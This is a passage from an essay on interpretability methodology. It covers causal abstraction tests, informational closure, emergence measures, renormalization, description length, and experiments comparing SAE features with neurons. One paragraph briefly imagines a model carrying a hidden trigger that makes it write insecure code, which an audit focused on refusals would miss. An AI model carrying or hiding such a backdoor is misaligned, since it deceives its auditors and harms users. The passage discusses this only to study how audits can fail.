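| Treats a side effect as a cause of the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong only about states that never occur | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a cause of the output as a side effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The backup path shows why omitted variables need testing. According to the explanation, x determines m and m determines the output. In the real system, the output also turns on if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is on. Both are normally off, so a test can reveal this path only if it changes them, for example by setting a to 1 and b to 0.

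Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can fail to detect that an explanation has the wrong intermediate value. For example, suppose a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while a false explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. If an interchange intervention copies m from a run with x = 5, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, but both give z = 13, so the explanation passes the test. Setting m to 6 in both reveals the mistake, because the system gives z = 9 and the explanation gives z = 7.

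The IIA results for the last two rows are puzzling. An interchange intervention uses only values that some input produces, so it should miss an error about states that never occur. It should also detect a cause that the explanation describes as a side effect, since copying that cause's value from another run changes the system's actual output but not its predicted output. The benchmark may therefore use a different version of IIA from the one described above. The case for checking intermediate and omitted variables doesn't depend on these two rows.

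For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to distinguish a false explanation from a true one almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisy. Explanations that are wrong on only a few inputs also take more interventions to detect. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in lists of 2 to 15 tokens, and tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. For a list of length ℓ, this happens once in ℓ inputs, and detecting it 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. At that rate, detecting an error that occurs on one input in 10,000 would take about 25,000 interventions. Since interpretability researchers often study features that are seldom active, random sampling could easily miss mistakes about them.

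The benchmark has other limits. Méloux and colleagues chose the score thresholds for accepting and rejecting explanations after seeing the results. At most two of the ten systems have omitted variables, so the evidence for testing for omitted variables comes mainly from the controlled experiments. The compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. Most importantly, the researchers supplied correct alignment maps. They acknowledge that CAE doesn't prevent someone from building a map complicated enough to make a bad explanation pass, so Sutter and colleagues' dilemma remains.

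### Choosing the interventions again

CAE is an average, so it needs an intervention distribution, just as EI does. Méloux and colleagues randomly choose how many variables to set, then which ones, and draw each value uniformly from the variable's range. They also have to decide how often and how strongly to disturb the omitted variables, because too much disturbance can cause problems. In the experiment with states that normally never occur, the added noise sometimes pushed the system into those states, which raised the error of the correct explanation and made the false one harder to detect.

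The choice of intervention distribution matters less here than it does for EI. An explanation that is right about every permitted intervention has zero error whatever the distribution. Two researchers using different distributions will therefore agree about exact abstractions, whereas with EI they can disagree about which description is best even when they know the system perfectly.

Researchers can still disagree about approximate abstractions, which are the usual case in trained networks. In the small matching network, aligning B₁ with one neuron gave an IIA of 69% when all inputs were equally common. If the first pair of inputs matched nine times in ten, the same faulty alignment would score 91%. A researcher who accepted anything above 90% would reject the alignment under the first input distribution and accept it under the second.

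### Several levels can pass

Causal abstraction can reject a description, but it often accepts more than one. The full neuron-by-neuron description always passes because it is the network itself. In the parity layer, the feature passes too. An algorithm with no intermediate variables also passes if it gives the right output for every input, even though it explains nothing about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues also cite a study in which several algorithms aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

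The benchmark includes similar cases. Méloux and colleagues simulate its processor, the MOS 6502, as transistors, as logic gates and as a set of instructions. The gate-level and instruction-level descriptions are both valid accounts of the transistors. The comparison covers only register values, which all three simulations share, so it cannot show which level would help someone understand a particular program or fault.

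A graded error score does not settle which higher-level description to use either. At low density, the simulated gas is described well by both the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the particles. The van der Waals equation has lower error when predicting pressure from volume and temperature (0.014 against 0.023), but the ideal gas law has lower error when predicting volume from pressure and temperature (0.040 against 0.052). The more accurate law depends on which variable someone wants to predict, and the differences are small enough that many people would use the easier equation.

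Méloux and colleagues say that a consistency measure cannot determine which valid abstractions are also good explanations, and they leave simplicity and the right level of description to future work. To choose among valid abstractions, researchers need a further criterion, such as how much each one compresses the network's behaviour.

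## Choosing a level by prediction, compression or purpose

Several rules could supply the further criterion that causal abstraction needs. Researchers could prefer a level whose future states can be predicted without information from lower levels, one that keeps only what matters at a larger scale, one that gives the shortest description, or one that best suits their question.

### Levels that predict their own future

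When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for levels with the same independence in any system. Let X be the microstate and Z the macrostate it belongs to. The level Z is informationally closed if, for futures of any length,

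I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

By the data-processing inequality, the left side can never exceed the right. When the two are equal, microscopic detail adds nothing to the forecast. Rosas and colleagues prove that in that case, the macro level already records every difference between microstates that affects the macro future.

One of their examples works like a machine that displays one coin and hides another. At each step, the machine moves the hidden coin to the display and tosses a new coin, which it hides. The display looks like a series of fair tosses, so its past gives 0 bits of information about its future. The hidden coin determines what the display will show next, so the full state, which includes that coin, gives 1 bit. The display is therefore not self-contained.

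The hidden coin passes the test only because it is pure noise. Each value is a fresh toss, so the coin's own past and the full state both give 0 bits of information about the next one. Rosas and colleagues rule out such cases by building the smallest machine that reproduces a level's behaviour, grouping together all pasts that lead to the same predictions. This machine has a single state both for pure noise and for a level that merges everything, so they count both levels as trivial.

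If a system's next state depends only on its present state, every dynamically consistent coarse-graining of it is informationally closed. But an informationally closed coarse-graining need not be dynamically consistent, because closure allows predictions based on the level's whole past. Suppose a system cycles through states a, b and c, and we merge a and b. The merger is inconsistent because the merged state leads to c from b but not from a. But the time since c last occurred determines which of the two states the system is in, so the level's next state can still be predicted perfectly from its past.

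Their most relevant example here is the Hopfield network, a model of memory whose n neurons each have the value 1 or −1. To store a set of patterns p¹, p² and so on, one sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σ pᵢᵘ pⱼᵘ, summed over the patterns u

The overlap between the current state x and pattern u is Zᵘ = (1/n) Σ pᵢᵘ xᵢ. It is 1 if the state matches the pattern and near 0 if the two are unrelated. The total input to neuron j then simplifies to

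hⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢ = Σ pⱼᵘ Zᵘ

where the first sum runs over neurons and the second over patterns. The state affects the next state only through the overlaps. If 1,000 neurons store five patterns, five numbers are enough to predict the next five numbers as well as the full state could.

Each overlap is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, which makes it a feature in the usual sense, so this is a clear case where a formal rule supports describing a network by features. However, five different mixtures of the overlaps would pass equally well, because they would distinguish the same states. The rule identifies the five-dimensional space that matters, but it doesn't establish that the individual patterns are the right directions within that space. The example is also much tidier than a trained network because its weights come directly from the patterns.

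The rule usually accepts several levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker that moves between the nodes of a network with two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty. One self-contained level records which community the walker is in, and another records only the size of that community. The full microscale and the description that merges everything also always pass. Rosas and colleagues treat the resulting hierarchy as a map of the system, so an analyst who needs one level still has to choose it. In real systems, where few levels pass exactly, the analyst must also decide how large a departure from the rule to tolerate.

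Finding closed levels is difficult in large systems because the machines are hard to estimate from data. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows how symmetry can help, by deriving closed levels from changes that leave a system's dynamics the same. In the urn model, swapping the labels on the balls doesn't affect how the system evolves, so we can ignore the labels and keep only the number of balls in each urn. Applying the rule to a trained network would also take some adaptation, since the 2024 theory assumes that a system's statistics stay the same over time, while each layer of a network has its own weights.

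### What a whole predicts beyond its parts

Informational closure compares a macro variable with the complete microstate, while another account of emergence compares it with the parts taken separately. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of eyes to illustrate the kinds of information involved. Information about colour is redundant because either eye alone provides it, but information about depth from stereoscopic vision is synergistic because it requires both eyes. Information that only one source provides is unique to that source. On this account, a macro variable is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. A stricter version requires that no group of up to k parts carries that information either.

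*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a set of on-off parts that starts in a random state. At each step the system keeps its parity (whether an odd or even number of parts are on) with some fixed probability, and its next state is otherwise random. If that probability is 0.9, the present parity gives 0.53 bits about the next parity. Any group that leaves out even one part gives none. The complete microstate also gives 0.53 bits, so parity has no information that the microscale lacks.

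Parity is also informationally closed, but the two accounts can give different answers. A neuron that copies its own value at every step is an informationally closed level, but it isn't emergent because a single part carries all the information.

The result also depends on what counts as a part. If Y is the output of an XOR gate with two random inputs, X₁ and X₂, all of the information about Y is synergistic. But the same inputs can be described by X₁ and a variable for whether exactly one input is on. That second variable alone predicts Y, so the synergy disappears. Mediano and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that a theory about wholes and parts should give different results for different parts.

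This sensitivity could help an analyst choose between neurons and features, because informational closure and EI can't distinguish two sets of variables that preserve the same states. High synergy among neurons would suggest that the network uses some variable that no single neuron represents. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* similarly describes causal emergence as a coarse-graining that absorbs synergy between micro variables into macro variables. But low synergy cannot be the only goal, because an analyst can always remove synergy by making the network's output one of the variables, as in the example with Y, without learning how the network computes that output.

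The usual practical measure takes what a macro variable V tells us about its own future and subtracts what each part tells us about it:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part i now; V next)

A positive Ψ establishes emergence, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for each part that carries it. Suppose V gives 1 bit of information about its own future and each of ten parts gives the same 0.3 bits about that future. Then Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds back the nine extra copies, 2.7 bits, which raises the score to 0.7. Further corrections handle information shared by smaller groups of parts.

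They tested this on animals moving in groups, with the group's centre of mass as V. For ten simulated birds in a rigid formation, the first correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. For schools of ten real fish, it rose from −0.01 to 0.98. Both changes are large and in the expected direction, but ten parts are few compared with a layer of 512 neurons. The correction also depends on the measure of redundancy. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any single part provides. This measure treats equal amounts as redundant even when the parts provide different information, so it can overstate emergence.

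The analyst has to supply V as well as the parts. One can calculate whether a system has any emergent variable without supplying V, but Mediano and colleagues say this is not currently feasible for large systems. In practice, the method can test a proposed feature but not find one.

### Removing detail and keeping what still matters

Renormalization is a family of methods that physicists use to work out which details of a system matter at larger scales. For example, physicists can model a magnet as a grid of tiny spins that each point up or down. They group the spins into small blocks, replace each block with a single spin, and adjust the strengths of the interactions so that the coarser grid gives the same large-scale measurements. Repeating this shows which interactions grow from step to step, called relevant, and which shrink, called irrelevant. After ten steps, an interaction that grows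 by 20% each time is about six times as strong as before, while one that halves each time has fallen to about a thousandth of its strength.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme that would do something similar for neural networks. A method of this kind would take a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a cutoff on that scale, and one or more observables, which are the behaviours or measurements to preserve. The analyst would also set an error budget for each observable. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on how much the discarded features could change the observables.

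A one-line network shows what such a limit means. Suppose four features, each between −1 and 1, determine an output:

y = 5a + 2b + 0.1c + 0.05d

With an error budget of 0.2, we can discard c and d, because together they change y by at most 0.15. With a budget of 0.1, we can discard only d. If the observable were instead a second output that depended on c alone, c would be the only feature worth keeping. Greenspan and colleagues accept this consequence and say that relevance always depends on the scale at which someone observes a system or intervenes on it.

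In a deep network, later layers can amplify a small contribution, so limits on its effect are much harder to prove. Greenspan and colleagues warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. Rare features carry a similar risk. An on-off feature that is active once in 10,000 inputs has about 1/2,500 of the variance of one that is active half the time. A method that ranked features by variance would discard it early, even if it triggered the behaviour a safety researcher most wanted to find.

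The proposal also addresses the size of an SAE's dictionary, which researchers currently have to choose. A small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a network has its own limit of resolution, set by its training data, architecture and training, and that the features in a good dictionary should be no finer than that limit. The choice would then depend on the network rather than the analyst. But they don't yet know how to measure the limit, and they expect different scales to be natural for different purposes.

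So far, the supporting results come from simpler settings. Greenspan and colleagues review work on very wide networks, where the mathematics is tractable and renormalization predicts how error falls as the amount of data grows. One method used renormalization to prune a toy autoencoder by removing the parameters that the data could not determine. Another rebuilt images of handwritten digits from statistics involving at most three pixels at a time, and a classifier could still recognize them. In work closer to interpretability, researchers have trained nested SAEs of increasing width. The narrow ones learn coarse features, and the wider ones add finer detail.

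None of these results gives a guarantee about a large language model. Greenspan and colleagues leave two central pieces for future work: a toy model of how features combine across scales, and a general tool for extracting such features from real networks. They also acknowledge that guarantees proved in simple cases may weaken in realistic ones. The proposal specifies well what a choice of level should deliver, but it doesn't yet include a procedure for choosing one.

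### The shortest total description

Description length offers a direct way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Imagine sending a colleague a complete record of what a network did on a set of inputs. We could send an explanation first, then just enough extra information to correct its mistakes. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = L(explanation) + L(data given the explanation)

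Both lengths are measured in bits. The second is the sum, over all inputs, of −log₂ of the probability the explanation assigned to what the network did. A result the explanation predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit. Statisticians call this rule minimum description length.

Suppose we have two accounts of how a layer of 512 neurons affects whether a classifier outputs "beagle". The neuron-level account lists a 16-bit weight for every neuron, which takes 8,192 bits, and its error averages 0.01 bits per input. The feature-level account picks ten features from a dictionary of 4,096, at 12 bits each, and gives each a 16-bit weight. This takes 280 bits, but the error averages 0.1 bits per input.

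| Account | Explanation (bits) | Total for 10,000 inputs | Total for 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 neurons | 8,192 | 8,292 | 18,192 |
| Ten features from a dictionary the reader already has | 280 | 1,280 | 100,280 |
| Ten features with their directions written out | 82,080 | 83,080 | 182,080 |

If the dictionary is already available, the feature-level account is shorter up to about 88,000 inputs. Beyond that, its larger error outweighs its brevity. More data can justify a more detailed explanation, but this means the best level depends on how much data we want to explain, even though the network stays the same.

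The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the dictionary. Each feature is a direction with 512 coordinates, so writing out ten of them takes 81,920 bits, which makes the neuron-level account shorter in both cases. The full dictionary would take about 34 million bits, and more if we included the rest of the SAE. If every explanation saved about 7,000 bits, as this one does on 10,000 inputs, the total savings would match the length of the dictionary after roughly 4,800 explanations. The case for features is therefore much stronger when one dictionary helps explain many behaviours than when a researcher cares about only one behaviour.

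Unlike informational closure, this rule normally picks one candidate from any set. The analyst still has to decide which inputs to include, how precisely to record the weights, and whether to count the dictionary. Switching between two general-purpose coding languages changes the length of the shortest possible description by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the difference between two explanations, as the dictionary is here.

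A short description of ordinary behaviour can also be wrong about the mechanism. If a fur neuron and a snout neuron always have high activations on the same pictures, an account that uses the wrong one may predict the output equally well. We can fix this by adding the results of interventions to the data, so that an account needs a longer list of corrections if it predicts those results wrongly. The score then depends on causal accuracy as well as brevity, but the analyst has to choose which interventions to include and how often.

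SAE training already makes a version of this trade-off. Greenspan and colleagues point out that it is still an open question how far this preference for sparse descriptions puts efficiency ahead of faithfulness to what the network computes.

### Letting the question decide

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that we need to understand an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It might add them one decimal digit at a time, carrying as needed, and it might do this with gears or a chip.

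The small matching network from the previous section fits this scheme. At the computational level, it outputs "yes" when both pairs match or neither does. At the algorithmic level, it checks each pair and then compares the two results. At the implementational level, it has ReLU neurons with particular weights. Each description covers a different aspect of the network, so none can replace the others. Knowing what the network computes doesn't reveal its algorithm, because many algorithms produce the same outputs. Rosas and colleagues see a parallel between Marr's levels and their own self-contained levels, which could be used to identify when a brain process carries out a computation independently of individual neurons.

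Marr's scheme does not determine how finely to describe a network within one of his levels, which depends on what someone wants to do. Consider InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. An auditor checking whether the classifier relies on cats' faces to recognize a tabby needs a feature for cats' faces, because a description of this neuron would include irrelevant information about cars. An engineer who plans to change one of the neuron's outgoing weights needs the neuron-level description, because the change will affect how the network handles both cats and cars.

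The obvious objection to choosing a level by purpose is that the choice would not be objective. Researchers who prefer features could choose questions that favour features, and no fact about the network could show that they are wrong. This approach would also leave open whether features are more than a convenience.

A defender can reply that the best level may still be objective once the question is fixed. Suppose a researcher specifies the effect to predict, the inputs and interventions to cover, and the largest acceptable error. The best description could then be the coarsest one that stays within that error, a criterion similar to proportionality. In the example with four features, anyone who wants to predict y to within 0.2 should keep a and b and discard the other two. Another researcher can check this, and can show that a rival description is too inaccurate or needlessly detailed.

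I find this reply convincing for well-defined questions, but few questions in interpretability start out that way.

The question "Is this model honest?" does not specify an effect, a set of inputs or an acceptable error, so two careful researchers could fill in those details differently and choose different levels. The rule also gives little guidance to someone exploring a network without knowing what to look for. An auditor who asks only about refusals could choose a description that predicts every refusal but omits a hidden trigger that makes the model write insecure code.

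## Evidence on whether features and circuits are better units than neurons

An auditor who chooses a feature for cats' faces over neuron 4e:55 assumes that the network uses that feature and that another analyst would find it. Experiments on language models test both assumptions, as well as the common view that neurons have too many meanings to serve as units of explanation.

### Interpretability scores

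Researchers usually score the interpretability of features and neurons automatically. A language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a description of it, and uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of correct predictions.

Features tend to do better than neurons on tests of interpretability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes an SAE with a million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. Most of the neurons that the researchers inspected by hand responded to several unrelated contexts.

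Much of this gap comes from the neurons' weaker activations. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how easy it is to tell one unit's activating texts from another's. Neurons did about as well as learned features when the test used only the texts that activate each unit most strongly, but their scores fell noticeably when it used texts from the whole range of activations.

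A good description predicts when a feature is active, but it doesn't show what the feature does or whether it was learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines in which random values replace part of what an SAE normally learns. The baselines scored about as well as trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). An interpretability score of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of the network, though these results don't prove that trained features are meaningless.

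### Changing behaviour through features

Stronger evidence comes from changing features and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this with groups of features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They ran the model on prompts about, for example, the capital of China, and formed the groups in four steps:

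1. At each layer, keep the five most active features for every token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, because they are usually too general.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as one group.

One group represented China and another represented capital cities. When Deng and colleagues set the China group to zero and amplified a group for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja" instead of "Beijing". They also changed the relation, so that a question about China's capital produced the answer "Chinese". The table shows how often the model gave the predicted new answer.

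| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method worked well for countries but much less well for verbs. Attempts to make the model give a synonym, an antonym or the past tense instead of the form requested almost never succeeded.

Deng and colleagues tested the groups on prompts worded differently from the ones used to find them, which makes the successes more convincing. However, they identified the country groups partly by removing each candidate and checking how the output changed, because automatic descriptions were too unreliable. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. The groups captured concepts more completely than individual features did, so a single feature may be too small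 a unit for these tasks. The experiments did not make the same comparison with groups of neurons.

Individual features can also have predictable effects. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights of a model and its SAE to predict which output words each feature promotes. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of features promoted closely related words, such as "freezer", "chilled" and "ice". Liu and Deng then set features of this kind to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the word each feature was predicted to promote most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparison feature of matched size. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against at most 0.13 for the comparison features. But this is a fairly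 easy test, because it covers only the word already predicted from the weights.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, because their expected effect is clear. Removing such features significantly lowered the logit of the matching word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE. Most of the effects were small, though. Among features for ordinary nouns, only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1.

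On the same underlying model, the effects of removing a feature also depended on the SAE. The damage lasted with some families of SAEs, but with another family the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues found that activation functions did not explain the difference, and they suspect the way the SAEs were trained. Whether a feature appears necessary therefore depends partly on the SAE used.

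A feature can point in the right direction but never fire when the real feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that stores 22 features, whose directions were known, in eight dimensions. Two of the 22 matching features in a well-trained SAE never fired when the real feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

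The earlier example in which one number stores a dog as 1 and a car as −1 shows how this can happen. One SAE direction lies along the line that both features use, but its activation cannot be negative, so it fires for dogs and never for cars. A researcher could still make the network register a car by subtracting that direction from the activations, even though the SAE feature cannot detect cars. Bal also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Only seven had a closely matching direction, and one of those was inert. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

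### Different dictionaries, different features

If an SAE found a network's basic units, a larger dictionary should contain the same features as a smaller one, plus any that the smaller one missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) combined features from SAEs of different sizes and showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained SAEs on the feature directions of other SAEs and found that large dictionaries contain features that aren't basic, because these features often split into combinations of features from smaller dictionaries. For instance, a feature for Einstein might combine features for scientists and for Germany. They suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, or looking for basic units in some other way.

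Most of the features that a larger dictionary adds seem to have little effect on the output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared SAEs ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features that fire at least occasionally grew from about 16,000 to 250,000, but the number whose estimated effect on the output passed a fixed threshold grew only from 328 to 1,427.

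These counts are not reliable estimates of the number of real features in the layer. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2% of the smallest dictionary would pass, which fixes the first count at 328. Their estimates of causal effect correlate well with the results of replacing activations (0.84) but poorly with the results of setting features to zero (0.36). The count also rose about ninefold when a random projection replaced the part of the SAE that detects features.

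Random starting points matter too. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. They trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They then counted how many features closely matched one in the other run, and how many of those also matched an individual neuron.

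| Features in the dictionary | Found again with another seed | Found again and matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only doubled the number of stable features, roughly, and their share of all features in the dictionary fell from about 30% to 2%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features.

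The instability may be less serious than it looks. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that independently trained SAEs can disagree about individual features and still cover the same subspaces, much as different mixtures of the overlaps in a Hopfield network can span the same space. If different runs agree on subspaces but not on individual features, claims about subspaces are safer.

### Circuits made of neurons

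A language model's neurons are in blocks called MLPs. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then combines them using another table of weights to produce its output. Earlier comparisons with SAEs often treated each coordinate of this output as a neuron, although it is already a mix of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations before mixing and got circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the outputs.

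They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". An attribution method estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

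With an improved attribution method, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, the score of a perfect circuit. This made them about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could usually change the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable causal roles, although selecting 23 of 257 by hand makes the circuit look tidier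 than it is.

Shabalin and Piotrowski followed this up by measuring how many learned features closely match single neurons. They compared 13 transcoders with the neurons of the underlying models, and called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, and accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

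Neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original layer. The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in their input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. It was about the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features.

Features still have advantages. Transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately and were much better at representing particular two-word phrases. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. Gemma 3 4B processed the Russian word for "red" with three polysemantic neurons, while some transcoders combined several neurons into a clean "red" feature. However, Shabalin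 and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such features.

Their "neurons" also differ from the ones defined at the start. They treated positive and negative activations of one neuron as separate units and ignored all but the strongest activations at each token. They also had to train a correction to the reduced set's output before it could replace the layer. The comparison therefore supports using processed neurons, at least in late layers, but doesn't show that raw neurons are always the best choice.

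The way a transcoder is trained can also affect how closely its features match neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's input directions near those of neurons, 92% of them were fairly close to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. Both versions reached the same training loss, so choosing between neurons and other features requires further evidence.

### Attribution graphs and selection cutoffs

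An attribution graph maps which features affect which others on a given input, and by how much. Researchers often compute the links from the effects of tiny changes and use them to predict the effects of larger interventions, such as setting a feature to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that these predictions can fail because many sparse autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features at each token.

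Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three candidates score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. An intervention that raises the third score by just 0.02 changes which features are active, moving the third feature's activation from zero to 0.51 and the second's from 0.50 to zero.

Li tested five public pairs of SAEs on small language models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in feature activations. The standard graph leaves out this effect because it holds the selection fixed. In one pair, its median error was 0.74, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li's graph, which selects the features again after the intervention, reduced the error to 0.12.

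However, the improved graph was worse at predicting the model's output on subject-verb agreement. The features that switched on or off at the SAE's cutoff suggested a larger change than occurred in the model, so many of the jumps are side effects of that cutoff. In an SAE without a fixed number of active features, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. A graph that describes an SAE more accurately can therefore be a worse description of the network.

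### Incompatible circuits

The circuits researchers find also depend on how they search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a connection, how to measure the effect and how large a circuit to accept, using only options from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

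The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale translated each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. The statements for two randomly chosen circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

Differences in size explain some of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had ten connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a small circuit lay entirely inside a large one, the two would share only 0.1% of their combined connections. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they pointed to, the circuits differed 27% of the time. Random circuits differed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry information.

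Different circuits might still perform the same computation by different routes, so Mahale tested whether they got the same sentences right. Their agreement was barely above what chance would produce given their accuracy, so they weren't interchangeable. But accuracy fell to about 51% for some circuit sizes, and circuits that inaccurate wouldn't be good explanations anyway. Mahale also tested only one model and one task. The study shows that defensible settings can produce contradictory accounts, but not that equally accurate circuits usually contradict each other.

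Even a circuit that predicts a network's output perfectly may not be unique, because networks can contain backup routes. Suppose an output turns on if either of two neurons, a or b, is on, and both turn on for pictures of dogs. A circuit containing only a predicts the output for every dog picture, and so does one containing only b. Disabling a alone leaves the output on, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that a plays no part.

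*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this situation overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where many explanations fit the observed data and nothing shows which one describes the mechanism. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help with underspecification, while overdetermination requires more informative interventions, such as disabling a and b together. The paper also cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for one behaviour, even in networks with random weights.

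### Controls for false discoveries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparently significant brain responses because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Without a correction, some of the model's activations appeared to correlate with whether film reviews were positive. A simple classifier could also predict the reviews' sentiment from the activations better than chance.

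The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. Researchers can randomize all the weights, reset a single block, rotate a layer's coordinates at random, or use a partly trained version of the network. Each control tests a different alternative explanation. The rotation is especially relevant to the choice of level, because an analysis that gives equally good results for a layer's neurons and for a random rotation of them is no reason to prefer the neurons.

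*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report the remaining error and the uncertainty in the result. The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. Neurons and features could both pass, so researchers also need to compare the two directly.

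### Deciding when two interpretations are equivalent

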